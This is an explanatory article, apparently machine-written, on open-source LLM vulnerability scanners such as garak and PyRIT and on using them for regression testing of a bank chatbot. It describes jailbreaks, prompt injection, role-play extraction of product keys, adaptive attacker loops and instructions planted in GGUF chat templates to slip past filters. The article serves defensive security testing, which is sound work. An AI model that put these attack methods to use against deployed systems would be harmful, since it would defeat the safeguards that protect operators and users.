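# Open-source LLM vulnerability scanners in automated security testing: pipelines, model backends and regression tests

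## What LLM vulnerability scanners are and which tools are in use

An LLM vulnerability scanner is a program that tests a large language model (LLM) or an application built on one. It sends prompts designed to cause misbehaviour and sorts the replies into passes and failures. Scanning is an automated form of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. The best-known scanners are open source, so anyone can download them, read their attacks and add new ones.

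A typical case is a retail bank's support chatbot, which Giskard, a company that makes one of these scanners, uses as the worked example in its documentation. Customers ask the chatbot about everyday banking, such as a lost card or a payment they want to dispute. The bank forbids it to recommend investments or reveal one customer's data to another. If the bank's developers change only the underlying model, replacing it with a newer one, they want to know whether the chatbot has become easier to misuse.

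### The parts of a scan

The *target* is the whole chatbot that the developers scan: the model, its settings, any filters around it, and its system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that the developers place before every conversation. *Probes* are modules that each supply the prompts for one kind of attack. garak, the scanner that NVIDIA maintains, has more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. A *connector* (a "generator" in garak) sends the prompts to the *model backend*, the software or service that runs the model, either on the developers' own machines or at a vendor. A *detector* then checks whether each reply shows that the attack worked. Some detectors search for telltale words, and some are language models, usually called *judges*. Detectors make mistakes, and *When Scanners Lie* (2026) examines how unstable their verdicts can be.

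A reply that the detector marks as a successful attack is a *hit*. The headline number of a scan is the *attack success rate*, or ASR:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{replies judged}}$$

Suppose the developers had scanned the old chatbot with 200 attack prompts, collected five replies to each, and got 20 hits. The attack success rate (ASR) would be 20 out of 1,000, or 2%, and the pass rate would be 98%. Garak's terminal output shows the number of passes, so a row ending in 840/840 means all 840 replies seemed acceptable.

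That first scan, saved with a record of exactly what the developers scanned and how, is the *baseline*. They now scan the chatbot with its new model and get 35 hits in 1,000 replies, an ASR of 3.5%. The higher score does not by itself establish a *regression*, which is a real worsening of the target's behaviour since the baseline. The 15 extra hits could come from a weaker model, chance, a detector that misclassifies replies because of the new model's style, or an update to the scanner itself.

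Many teams would automate the second scan. It can be one of the tests in *continuous integration* (CI), the practice of building and testing software automatically each time it changes. A *gate* is a rule in the CI pipeline that blocks a change or a release when a result crosses a limit. With a limit of 3%, the bank's old chatbot passes, but the new one does not ship until somebody has looked at the hits.

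garak was not designed mainly for regression testing. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a tool for exploring a system and discovering problems, and argues that treating its results as a benchmark would be pointless. The paper expects results to vary with configuration and context, and holds that security cannot be reduced to a set of success rates. This objection applies most strongly to rankings of models. Comparing a chatbot with an earlier version of itself under a fixed configuration is less ambitious, but the objection still partly applies, because using the results as a gate means acting on a success rate. Several projects now advertise something like this comparison. Giskard offers to catch regressions, and PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit, offers repeatable assessments.

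### What the probes try to do

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce material its developers trained or instructed it to refuse, often by framing the request as fiction or role-play. In *direct prompt injection*, a user types instructions meant to override those of the application's builder, for example telling the bank's chatbot that its ban on investment advice no longer applies. In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker places instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an uploaded document, and the model follows them as if they were legitimate. *Data leakage* occurs when a reply discloses something the system should keep private, such as another customer's details, the system prompt, or passages the model memorised from its training data.

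Scanners also test for failures that can happen without an attacker in the conversation. One garak probe checks whether a model recommends software packages that do not exist. An attacker could register one of the invented names and publish malicious code under it, which programmers might then install on the model's recommendation.

Which of these counts as a failure depends on what the application is for. A brokerage's chatbot may well be allowed to discuss funds, but the same reply from the bank's chatbot is a breach. Derczynski and colleagues argue that a model has no failure mode if nobody has set a policy for it, and that coaxing nasty text out of it may be bad form but is not a security issue. So the bank has to write down what its chatbot must not do before an ASR means much. With Giskard, the developer describes the chatbot in plain language and the scanner generates attacks on the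 constraints in that description, so it can't target a rule the developer forgot to mention.

### Why one prompt gets different replies

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the scores become probabilities, and the backend draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This drawing is *sampling*. A setting called *temperature* controls how adventurous it is. If token *i* has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

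$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the top-scoring tokens. At temperature zero the backend always takes the top-scoring token, which removes the deliberate randomness, but some other sources of variation remain.

Temperature can have a large effect on a scan's results, even when the model and prompt stay the same. For example, an attack prompt might leave the bank's chatbot with only two possible opening tokens, one that leads to a refusal and one that leads to compliance, with probabilities of 95% and 5% at temperature 1. The chance of compliance would then fall to about 0.3% at temperature 0.5 and rise to about 19% at temperature 2.

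Backends often also apply *top-p*, which restricts the draw to the most probable tokens, taking just enough to reach a given share of the total probability. A sample garak configuration from NVIDIA sets the temperature to 0.1 and top-p to 0.7. Under those settings, the compliant opening in this example could not appear, because the refusal alone accounts for more than 70% of the probability. If the live chatbot ran at temperature 1 with no top-p limit, about one in twenty customers who sent the prompt would get the forbidden answer, and the scan would not have detected the problem.

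Because of this randomness, garak requests five replies to each prompt by default. But an attack that works one time in twenty will succeed at least once in five tries only about 23% of the time, so one scan can find the weakness and the next scan of the same chatbot can miss it.

### How far the comparison with network scanners holds

Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak's mechanics on Nmap, a program that maps a computer network by sending packets of data to machines and analysing the replies. Garak's probes send prompts instead of packets, and its detectors analyse the responses. The researchers also compare garak to Metasploit, a shared collection of working attacks on known flaws, because a contributor who learns of a new attack on language models can add it to garak by writing one new probe.

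LLM vulnerability scanners send probes much as network scanners do, but they analyse the responses differently. A network scanner can often identify which program and version a machine is running, then look that version up in a list of known flaws. The result can be wrong if the scanner misidentifies the version, but the lookup requires no interpretation. An LLM scanner's detector has to classify free-text replies, which can be ambiguous. A chatbot might refuse in the first sentence and comply in the third, or comply with an answer that is useless to an attacker.

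AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent, does both jobs. According to Zorz (2026) in *AI-Infra-Guard*, one part of the tool identifies running AI services and checks them against more than 1,600 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Its developers told Zorz that false alarms there depend purely on how accurately the tool identifies the software. Another part asks a language model whether an "agent skill", a package that extends what an AI agent can do, looks malicious. On a public set of 5,520 human-labelled samples, that part wrongly flagged between 1.20% and 18.67% of the clean skills, depending on the model used. Classifying a skill's files differs from classifying a chatbot's reply, but both require interpreting text, and changing what does the interpreting can change the error rate fifteenfold. Tencent's own technical report, *Securing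 the AI Agent* (2026), concludes that no single detection method fits every layer of an AI system.

Simple word-matching brings a detector closer to the Nmap model, but Derczynski and colleagues note that such detectors, like virus signatures, each catch a single known issue and do not generalise to new ones.

A flaw in version 2.3 of a web server is present in every copy of that version until someone installs the fix. A hit on the bank's chatbot, however, is specific to one combination of model, system prompt, filters and settings, and it may not reappear on the next try. Vendors also update hosted models while customers are using them, sometimes from one day to the next.

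### The main tools

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) names PyRIT, garak, promptfoo and Meta's CyberSecEval as the most widely adopted frameworks. The table adds Giskard, AI-Infra-Guard and Inspect, a framework from a British government institute. CyberSecEval and Inspect are evaluation suites, designed mainly to measure models on defined tests rather than to find vulnerabilities in a particular application.

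| Tool | Owner | Licence | Release | Interface | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 0.18.0 | Command line | Broad scan of a model or application for known kinds of weakness |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | 1.2.1 | Command line, graphical interface, Python framework | Scripted attacks, including ones that unfold over several turns |
| promptfoo | OpenAI | MIT | 0.125.1 | Command line with configuration files, code library | Testing and red teaming applications, including in CI |
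| Giskard | Giskard | Apache 2.0 | 3.0.1 | Python library | Tests and generated attacks for chatbots and agents |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Tencent | Apache 2.0 | 4.6.9 | Web platform | Scanning AI infrastructure, agents and their add-ons; jailbreak tests |
| CyberSecEval | Meta | MIT | Numbered editions (the second dates from 2024) | Benchmark code and datasets | Measuring the cybersecurity risks of models |
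| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | MIT | 0.3.288 | Command line, Python | General evaluations of models and agents |

Release numbers for these tools date quickly. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), an online comparison that took its figures from GitHub on 9 November, lists garak 0.17.1 and Microsoft's PyRIT 1.1.0, but the download pages for both tools have since listed newer versions. This complicates comparisons with a baseline, because garak's standard installation command fetches the newest version. A pipeline that runs the command before every scan will eventually compare results from different versions of garak.

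The tools differ more in how people use them than in the attacks they include. garak comes with a ready-made collection of probes and by default runs every active one against the target. PyRIT suits security teams that want to compose their own attacks, and it can run attacks in which a model steers the target over several turns, using images or audio as well as text. promptfoo suits developers because it works from a configuration file kept alongside the application's code. Giskard's *Evals, Red Teaming and Test Generation for Agentic Systems*, a library for wrapping a chatbot in ordinary Python tests, also suits developers.

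AI-Infra-Guard has the broadest scope of the seven tools and needs the most care to install. Its open-source version has no login and holds the keys to every model it evaluates, so its developers tell users to put it behind a separate access control. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is the most general of the seven. The introductory example in its documentation is a non-security test of whether a model can work out what a person in a story falsely believes.

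### Who owns the scanners

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, the company behind the scanner of the same name. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and to keep developing the open-source project. A week later, Promptfoo reported that it had joined OpenAI. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the company's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised that the tool would remain open source and keep supporting a diverse range of providers and models.

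NVIDIA, Microsoft and Tencent also develop language models, so four of the five scanners in the table belong to companies that can use them to test their own products. These companies have an interest in keeping the tools effective. NVIDIA runs garak on its own models before release and calls this a highest-priority assessment in a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The same paper scored NVIDIA zero for open-ended red teaming by third parties, because garak collects instances of known attack types, whereas the criterion calls for qualified experts to look for risks that nobody has yet listed.

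A model vendor that owns a scanner decides which probes it includes, which run by default and what the detectors count as failure. Because the vendor's own models will appear in the results, it has an incentive to favour them, which is a reason for care but not proof of bias. How much any bias matters depends on which models are compared. If the bank moves from one OpenAI model to the next and scans both with promptfoo, any bias towards OpenAI's models would affect both scans in much the same way and mostly cancel out. If the bank moves from an Anthropic model to an OpenAI one, the bias would not cancel out and would look like an improvement. In that case, it makes sense to run another scanner with a different owner and read a sample of the replies. Even an independent tool may rely on a vendor's model, as Giskard's ready-made check of whether an answer is grounded in its sources uses an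 OpenAI model as its judge by default.

The open licences protect users by letting anyone inspect promptfoo's probes, keep using an old version or start a separate project from the code. The licences do not require OpenAI to write new attacks or maintain connectors to its competitors' models. The free Community edition also has a monthly limit, which Agent Security Index puts at 10,000 probes, and a team that scans on every code change could use that up.

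## How a scan generates attacks and records results

Suppose the bank's developers choose garak for their baseline scan and begin with one kind of attack, direct prompt injection. They put the chatbot's address and the scan's settings in a configuration file, `bank.yaml`, and type one command:

```
garak --config bank.yaml --spec probes.promptinject
```

garak reads the settings, works out which probes and detectors to run, starts the connector and passes everything to a *harness*, the component that manages the scan. Once the detectors have scored the replies, an *evaluator* converts the scores into passes and hits.

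### Settings and defaults

garak checks five places for each setting, in this order, and uses the first value it finds: the command line, the configuration file named in the command, a site-wide file on the user's machine, the core file that ships with garak, and the code of the individual plugin. The site-wide file is easy to forget, and it can cause the same command to run different scans on two colleagues' machines. This happens, for example, if one of them has lowered the number of replies in that file and `bank.yaml` does not set the number. `--list_config` prints the active settings without starting a scan.

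These are the defaults that most affect the numbers:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `generations` | 5 | Replies requested for each prompt |
| `soft_probe_prompt_cap` | 256 | Preferred maximum number of prompts per probe |
| `eval_threshold` | 0.5 | Detector score at which a reply becomes a hit |
| `seed` | None | Starting point for random choices |
| Buffs | None | Rewriting of prompts before garak sends them |
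| `extended_detectors` | Off | Whether a probe's secondary detectors run too |

NVIDIA's notes for release 0.18.0 confirm the five replies. NVIDIA's *Configuration Schema*, a reference for garak jobs, gives the same number of replies, the same threshold and no seed. The cap of 256 is the documented default for version 0.13.1. A new release can change any of these, so writing the values into `bank.yaml` is safer than relying on the defaults.

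If the developers scan the bare model instead of the finished chatbot, garak by default supplies its own system prompt where the connector and the probe allow it. The standard text is "You are an AI model and this is a system prompt", which doesn't include the bank's ban on investment advice. Unless the developers replace it with the chatbot's real system prompt, the scan tests the model without that rule.

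### Choosing the probes

A default run, with every active probe, can take 80,000 requests or more. Few teams want that on a first try.

The `--spec` option narrows the choice of probes. According to garak's *run.spec selection grammar*, it accepts a module of probes, a single probe, a tag or a tier, and a minus sign before an item excludes it. Tags link probes to outside lists of risks, such as the Top 10 for language model applications from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Tiers rank the probes, and choosing tier 2 also includes tier 1. Naming a module selects only its active probes, so a developer has to name inactive ones individually.

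Older guides to garak use `--probes`, `--probe_tags` and `--buffs`. The garak command-line reference marks all three as deprecated in favour of `--spec`, and a `--fix` option updates old configuration files. For a baseline, an explicit list of probes is better than "every active probe", because the set of active probes can grow with the next release.

### Rewriting the prompts

A probe wraps each of its prompts in an *attempt*, which garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* defines as one unique try at breaking the target. The attempt later stores the target's replies and their scores alongside the prompt.

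Before sending the attempts, garak can alter them with *buffs*. A buff takes a list of attempts and returns changed versions, for example in lower case, another language or a different encoding. garak's *Buffs* also lists paraphrasing as a use. Derczynski and colleagues liken the method to fuzzing, in which testers feed a program many altered inputs to see which break it. The bank's filter might block one wording of an attack but let a paraphrase through, and a scan without buffs would miss this.

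If the developers have 40 prompts and a buff returns three paraphrases of each, garak sends 120 prompts and collects 600 replies instead of 200. By default, it leaves out the 40 originals. An analyst could then tell from a high ASR that the paraphrases work, but not whether paraphrasing helped, since the originals might have worked just as well. Turning on `buffs_include_original_prompt` adds the originals back, for a total of 800 replies. Garak's guidance for buff developers recommends storing the original attempt's identifier with each altered copy so that an analyst can match the pairs afterwards.

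### Sending the prompts

The connector then sends each prompt and collects five replies. Some backends return several replies to one request. For the others, garak sends the prompt five times.

A probe that reaches the cap of 256 prompts, with five replies to each, produces 1,280 replies. The cap is soft because not all probes enforce it. The maintainers advise against going below two replies per prompt, since a single reply can miss intermittent behaviour. Reducing the number from five to two lowers the chance of catching an attack that works one time in twenty from about 23% to about 10%.

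The missing seed also adds variation, because a probe that draws its prompts at random from a larger set can draw different ones on the next run. Setting a seed makes garak's own random choices repeatable. The model's sampling happens in the backend, and only some connectors accept a separate seed for it.

### Scoring the replies

Each detector looks for one kind of failure and gives every reply a score between 0 and 1. Under the default rule in garak's *Scan evaluation*, a score of 0.5 or higher is a hit. The threshold doesn't affect detectors that return only 0 or 1, such as a simple word match, but it strongly affects the results of classifiers that return graded scores. A reply that scores 0.6 is a hit under the default but a pass under a threshold of 0.7, so a team can lower its ASR by editing one line of the configuration, without changing the chatbot.

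The default harness, `probewise`, uses the detectors that each probe recommends. Each probe names one primary detector and sometimes a few extended ones, which stay off unless developers enable them. For example, one garak probe uses a sentimental role-play to try to get a model to reveal Windows product keys. Its primary detector looks for the keys, while its extended detector looks for signs that the model failed to refuse. A model that plays along without supplying a key would pass the first check and fail the second, but only the first runs by default. Developers can override the probes' recommendations with the `pxd` harness, which, according to garak's *Managing it*, runs all the chosen probes against all the chosen detectors.

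Some replies get no score, perhaps because the target returned nothing usable. Garak counts these separately as "nones" and leaves them out of the total. If the bank's backend fails on a quarter of the requests, Garak calculates the ASR from the remaining three quarters, and the percentage alone doesn't show that any requests failed.

### A worked example

The developers' scan uses 40 prompts with five replies each, which makes 200 replies. The detector marks 12 of them as hits:

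$$\text{ASR} = \frac{12}{200} = 6\%$$

The 6% leaves out how the hits fall across the prompts. Twelve different prompts may each have worked once, or three prompts may account for all 12 hits. An attacker can repeat a prompt until it works, so garak's *Reporting* describes a second measure, *hit@k*: the chance that at least one of *k* replies to a prompt is a hit, averaged over the prompts. The formula comes from Chen and colleagues (2021), who used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to measure how often a model solves a programming task within *k* tries. For a prompt with *n* scored replies and *c* hits,

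$$\text{hit@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* replies, drawn at random from the *n*, contain no hit. The two patterns of 12 hits give these results:

| Pattern of hits | hit@1 | hit@2 | hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 prompts with one hit each | 6% | 12% | 30% |
| 3 prompts with 5, 5 and 2 hits | 6% | 6.75% | 7.5% |

In the first case, an attacker willing to retry has 12 prompts to choose from, though each works only some of the time. In the second case, almost all the prompts are harmless, but two work every time, so the developers can reproduce those failures and fix them. By default, Garak reports hit@1, and also hit@5 when there are five replies. The developers can request other values.

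The maintainers argue that the plain ASR understates the risk, because a jailbreak that works on one reply in five is still a working jailbreak. This is a reasonable argument, but hit@*k*, with *k* set to the full number of replies, tends to rise when developers request more replies. A hit@5 from one scan is therefore not directly comparable with a hit@10 from another.

### The three output files

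The fullest record, and the one to keep as a baseline, is a report file in JSONL, a format in which every line is a separate structured record. According to garak's *FAQ*, it contains the model's parameters, all the prompts and replies, and the scores that link them to the verdicts. The developers could therefore run a better detector over the old replies later without querying the old chatbot, which may no longer exist.

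Garak gives each attempt a status of 0 before sending it, 1 when the replies have arrived, and 2 after the detectors have scored them. It writes an entry to the file at both of the later stages, so a script that counts every attempt line will count many attempts twice. In the summary at the end of the file, the absolute score is a pass rate but the hit@*k* figures beside it are hit rates, so they run in opposite directions.

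After each pair of probe and detector finishes, garak adds an evaluation entry with the totals. If there are at least 30 results, the entry also includes a confidence interval, a range that accounts for random variation in the model's replies.

The hit log is a second JSONL file that contains only the successful attacks. Reading it is the quickest way to see what went wrong, and a few dozen entries will often reveal a misfiring detector. The log can't serve as a baseline because it omits the replies that passed, which are needed to calculate an ASR.

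The HTML report summarizes the results for human readers. It groups them by module or by a list of risks such as OWASP's, then by probe, then by detector, and grades them from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). A group takes the grade of its weakest member, however well the others do. Derczynski and colleagues warn that the choice of risk list changes where the failures seem to concentrate.

Each result in the HTML report has an absolute grade and a relative one. The relative grade is based on a Z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between the target's score and the average for a set of recently tested models and systems. A negative Z-score is worse than average. The relative grade helps newcomers who don't know whether 6% is a lot for this probe. It is risky to use for comparing two scans run months apart, because the target's grade can fall when the maintainers add stronger models to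 the comparison set.

In the FAQ, garak's maintainers answer "No" when asked whether its results have scientific validity, and explain that the probes share no common scale. A pass rate of 90% on prompt injection and 80% on data leakage therefore does not necessarily mean that leakage is the bank's bigger problem. Comparing two runs of the same probe on the same chatbot is fairer, but only if both runs send the same attacks, which depends on where the attacks come from.

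### Four sources of attacks

Garak mostly takes its attacks from lists that people wrote in advance. The other scanners rely more on models to write the attacks, either before or during the scan.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Cost beyond the target's replies | Can the same attacks run again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list (much of garak) | The name of a probe | Prompts written in advance | None for producing the attacks | Yes, with the same version and selection of prompts |
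| Generated from requirements (Giskard) | A description of the application and its rules | Prompts aimed at those rules | Model calls to write the prompts | Only if the developers save the prompts |
| Adaptive dialogue (PyRIT) | An objective, an attacker model and a scorer | A conversation and a verdict | An attacker call and a scorer call on most turns | The transcript can, but the attacker's adaptation cannot |
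| Generated from a configuration file (promptfoo) | A YAML file describing the application and the tests wanted | A file of test cases | Model calls to write the cases | Yes, for single prompts in the saved file |

A *fixed list* of attacks takes few resources to run and is repeatable, but everyone can read it, including the people who train models. Derczynski and colleagues observe that defenders can optimise against known attacks without caring whether the defence generalises, so the ASR on a public list can fall while new attacks succeed as often as before. They also concede that a set plan makes an audit brittle and covers only part of what users might type, so garak includes some adaptive probes. In one of them, a model fine-tuned on conversations that had led other models to fail holds a dialogue with the target. A scan of all active probes can therefore include both attacks that repeat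 exactly and attacks that vary between runs.

*Giskard* uses a model to write prompts from the developers' own description of the chatbot. To test the bank's ban on recommending investments, the model might write messages from a customer who has just inherited money and keeps asking where to put it. Public lists of jailbreaks are unlikely to include this scenario, but the bank has far more reason to worry about it than about most famous jailbreaks.

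Generating prompts with a model adds a second source of randomness. A model that writes 40 prompts on Monday will probably write a different 40 on Friday, some of them harder. If the developers generate new prompts for the new chatbot and the ASR rises from 6% to 9%, they can't tell how much of the change comes from the chatbot and how much from the prompts. They can avoid this problem by saving Monday's prompts and sending them again. If they add a rule to the description, however, they need new prompts to test it, and those have no earlier score to compare with.

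*Promptfoo* also uses a model to write tests from a description, but it saves them as part of the process. Developers state the chatbot's purpose and list the kinds of attack they want in a YAML file. One command writes the test cases to a second file, and another sends them to the chatbot. Developers can store this second file with the application's code, review it like any other change, and regenerate it only when they choose to. Promptfoo also has ready-made checks that use a model to grade whether an answer meets stated requirements or agrees factually with a reference answer. Even when the saved tests stay the same, the model may grade the same answer differently from one run to the next.

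### PyRIT's attack loop

PyRIT can send fixed prompts as well, but its distinctive feature is the adaptive dialogue. In the design that Microsoft published in 2024, an *orchestrator* runs the attack in a loop:

1. The developers write an objective in plain language, such as getting the chatbot to reveal its system prompt.
2. An attacker model reads the objective and writes an opening message.
3. A *converter* may alter the message, much as a buff does in garak, by translating it, encoding it or turning it into an image or speech.
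4. The target replies.
5. A *scorer* judges the reply. It can be a simple rule, a conventional classifier or another language model, and it can return a yes or no, a number on a scale, or a category.
6. If the objective has not been met, the attacker model reads the conversation so far and writes the next message. The loop ends when the scorer reports success or the conversation reaches its limit on turns.

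PyRIT automatically stores every exchange in memory, including each message before and after conversion. A tester who saw only the encoded text might not know what the attacker model had asked for.

Microsoft tested the loop on Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. Its ten levels have progressively stronger defences. With GPT-4o as the attacker model, PyRIT extracted the passwords for levels 1 to 4. The task was easier because Gandalf kept no memory of earlier messages, while the attacker model could learn from every failed attempt. The experiment shows that the loop works, but it doesn't provide a success rate for comparison with other scans. Stronger evidence of PyRIT's usefulness is that Microsoft's AI red team had used it in more than 100 operations by then.

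Adaptive attacks need more model calls. If the developers set 40 objectives and allow up to ten turns for each, the scan can need 1,200 calls: 400 replies from the chatbot, 400 messages from the attacker model and 400 verdicts from a model acting as scorer. The garak example needed 200 chatbot replies. The calls also get longer as each conversation grows, because the attacker model has to process the conversation so far before writing each new message.

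The denominator changes too. A dialogue that succeeds on its eighth turn counts as one success out of one objective, an ASR of 100%. Counting each reply separately would give 12.5%, because the chatbot's first seven replies were acceptable. A team that moves from garak to PyRIT and compares the ASRs would be comparing different quantities.

Developers can replay a dialogue against a new chatbot by resending the stored messages word for word, but the attacker model wrote its second message in answer to the old chatbot's first reply. If the new chatbot opens differently, the rest of the script may make no sense, and a pass then shows little more than that the old conversation no longer fits. Developers can instead run the attacker model again with the same objective. Its attacks then adapt to the new chatbot, which is closer to what a real attacker would do, but they differ every time, so developers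 need many more dialogues to average out the random variation. Regression tests can reasonably combine a quick set of fixed prompts for every change with fresh dialogues before a major release.

### Context-aware scanning in garak

A fixed probe normally ties an attack method to one goal. The product-key probe, for example, uses its role-play only to ask for product keys. If the chatbot refuses, the developers can't tell whether the role-play itself is ineffective or the model is especially resistant to requests for product keys.

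garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a newer design that separates the two. The *technique* is how the attack is delivered, such as a role-play. The *intent* is the behaviour that the attack tries to obtain, such as hate speech. The developers can then run one technique against many intents, or approach one intent with many techniques.

Intents come from a shared catalogue with four branches: Chat, Tasks, Meta and Safety. Each intent has a code made up of a letter for the branch, three digits for the category and sometimes a suffix for a specific behaviour. For instance, S005 is toxicity, and S003 is illegal material, which covers five narrower behaviours, including product keys. Every intent comes with a short instruction, which the technique wraps in its own template to make the prompts. If the developers name no intent, garak uses the whole Safety branch. Only probes built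 to switch intents can do so, while ordinary probes keep the goal their authors gave them.

The results form a grid with techniques as rows and intents as columns. Failures across a whole row suggest that the technique works whatever the intent, and failures down a whole column suggest that the behaviour is easy to elicit from the model. Each cell counts the verdicts of all the detectors used, so 200 replies each scored by two detectors appear as 400 evaluations.

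The feature also adds a check that most ASRs lack, which is whether the target will produce a behaviour when somebody simply asks for it. Garak's maintainers call the resulting record the *observed policy*. If the bank's chatbot recommends funds to any customer who asks, a 6% ASR for an elaborate jailbreak is irrelevant, and the bank should fix its system prompt before it worries about attackers. Garak's code can also compare two policies and list their differences. If the bank changed models, that would give it a readable list of what the new chatbot does when simply asked that the old one did not.

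As of July 2026, the maintainers described context-aware scanning as experimental and incomplete. They did not have tests for every behaviour in the catalogue, since each one needs a validated detector. The catalogue is not meant to be exhaustive, so it may have no code for a rule as specific as the bank's. Yet companies have begun to build on the feature. Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Test model safety with automated risk assessment* gives customers instructions for running garak's intent scans as automated jobs on their own clusters.

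## Connecting a scanner to local models, hosted APIs and whole applications

A connector delivers the attacks, whether they come from a list or from a model, and the bank's developers can choose the destination. They can load the target model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, inside garak itself. They can also run the model on one of the bank's servers, rent access to it from a provider, or scan the finished chatbot through the web interface that customers use. The same 40 prompts can produce a different attack success rate in each of these four setups, even if the model has the same name.

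### Four kinds of target

In the simplest arrangement, the scanner runs the model on its own machine and needs no network. The developers name a model from Hugging Face, a public collection of open models, or a file in GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one file. garak's connector loads the model into memory, converts each prompt to tokens, runs the model and converts the result back to text. garak's maintainers explain that memory seldom has room for a second copy of the model, so the replies come one after another. Such a scan often takes days and sometimes weeks. Local connectors also tend to crash during a scan, because they have to start and manage every model themselves, and new models bring untested edge cases.

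A model server, such as vLLM, llama.cpp, Ollama or NVIDIA's NIM, takes over that work by loading a model once and then answering requests over a network. garak sends the server a list of messages, with settings such as the temperature, and the server returns the reply as structured text. Many of these servers copy the format of OpenAI's API, so garak can use one connector for several of them by changing the address. The server can work on many requests at once, and garak can resend any that fail.

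Requests to a provider's API look almost the same, but the provider owns the machines, chooses the serving software and charges for every token. Suppose a default scan sends 80,000 requests, averaging 200 tokens per prompt and 150 per reply, and the provider charges $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. The prompts cost $48 and the replies cost $144. If the model reasons at length and writes 2,000 tokens per reply, the replies cost $1,920.

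When garak scans the complete chatbot, it sends only what a customer would type. The chatbot adds its system prompt, may look up documents, runs its filters, calls the model and returns what the customer would see. This is the system the bank cares about and the hardest to connect to. Walton (2026), in *LLMHaxor Update*, lists problems he still meets as a professional tester, such as keeping a session alive, obtaining login credentials and noticing when they expire. Chat interfaces increasingly stream replies over WebSockets, which keep a connection open, and he had to write an adapter for them. He also warns that a badly formatted message can lead a tester to examine the wrong layer.

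| Target | Speed | Cost | Who receives the prompts | Common failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights inside garak | Slow, one reply at a time | Hardware | Nobody else | Crashes, too little memory |
| Model server in the organisation | As fast as the hardware allows | Hardware and upkeep | The organisation | Wrong template or default settings |
| Provider's API | Fast, up to the provider's rate limit | Every token | The provider | Rate limits, filters, silent updates |
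| Complete application | As fast as its slowest part | Whatever the application's own model costs | The organisation and any provider it uses | Expired logins, error messages that look like replies |

### A REST connection to the bank's chatbot

Suppose the bank's chatbot accepts messages over REST, a common convention for exchanging data between programs on the web. garak has no way of knowing the chatbot's message format, so the developers describe it in a file:

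```
{
  "rest": {
    "RestGenerator": {
      "name": "bank chatbot",
      "uri": "ADDRESS OF THE CHATBOT",
      "method": "post",
      "headers": {"Authorization": "Bearer $KEY"},
      "req_template_json_object": {"message": "$INPUT"},
      "response_json": true,
      "response_json_field": "$.reply.text",
      "request_timeout": 60
    }
  }
}
```

For each request, garak replaces `$INPUT` with the attack prompt and `$KEY` with an access key that it reads from outside the file. The chatbot might send back:

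```
{"status": "ok", "reply": {"text": "I can't recommend investments."}}
```

The `response_json_field` line gives the location of the reply within this structure, and only the text there goes to the detector. By default, the connector waits 20 seconds for an answer, according to garak's reference page. That can be too short for a slow model. Warnecke, in *AI Security in Action*, allows 300 seconds when he connects garak to a model hosted on Databricks, a data platform. The template has placeholders only for the prompt and the key, so developers who want to set the temperature or reply length have to write those values into the template.

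Now suppose the attack asks for investment advice, and the detector searches the reply for a recommended fund. If it finds none, it records a pass. Several very different events would produce a reply with no fund in it:

| What happened | What the detector receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | A refusal | Correct pass |
| The model's server was down | "Sorry, something went wrong" | False pass |
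| The login had expired | "Please sign in to continue" | False pass |
| The model used up its token limit before answering | Empty text | False pass, unless garak leaves the reply unscored |
| A filter blocked the prompt | A stock apology | Pass for the chatbot, but no evidence about the model |

garak can deal with errors that the chatbot reports as errors. It retries when the response carries code 429, which means "too many requests", and developers can list other codes that should make it skip the query. But many applications catch an internal failure and send the customer a polite sentence with a code that means success. garak then has no reason to treat the sentence as anything but a reply.

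The earlier scan found 12 hits in 200 replies, or 6%. Suppose the developers repeat it during a partial outage, and 50 of the 200 replies are error messages. If the chatbot still fails on 6% of the other 150, there will be 9 hits:

$$\frac{9}{200} = 4.5\% \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \frac{9}{150} = 6\%$$

The outage looks like an improvement in security. If the detector instead counted every reply without a refusal as a hit, the same 50 messages would push the attack success rate above 25%. A simple precaution is to mix in some harmless questions with known answers, such as a branch's opening hours, and discard the run if the chatbot can't answer them. Another is to search the report file for identical replies to unrelated prompts.

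A block by a filter is a legitimate pass for the chatbot as a whole, because customers face the same filter. The developers should still count blocks separately from refusals, because the filter may belong to the provider, and the bank would lose it by moving the model elsewhere.

Conversation history can also distort results. garak's ready-made connector for Rasa, a framework for building chatbots, gives every message the same sender name, "garak". A chatbot that keeps one history per sender might treat 200 separate attacks as a single long conversation, in which its early refusals influence later replies. Each prompt should start a new session unless the attack is meant to take several turns.

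### Why the same model behaves differently on different backends

A *chat template* converts a list of messages into the layout a chat model expects, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. GGUF files carry the template alongside the weights (NobodyWho, *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*). If a server applies the wrong template, the model may not recognise the system prompt as instructions, and a scan will then exaggerate the model's weakness. Fogel (2025) reports in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* that an attacker can also plant instructions in a GGUF file's template, where they are added after filters check the user's messages and before filters check the model's replies.

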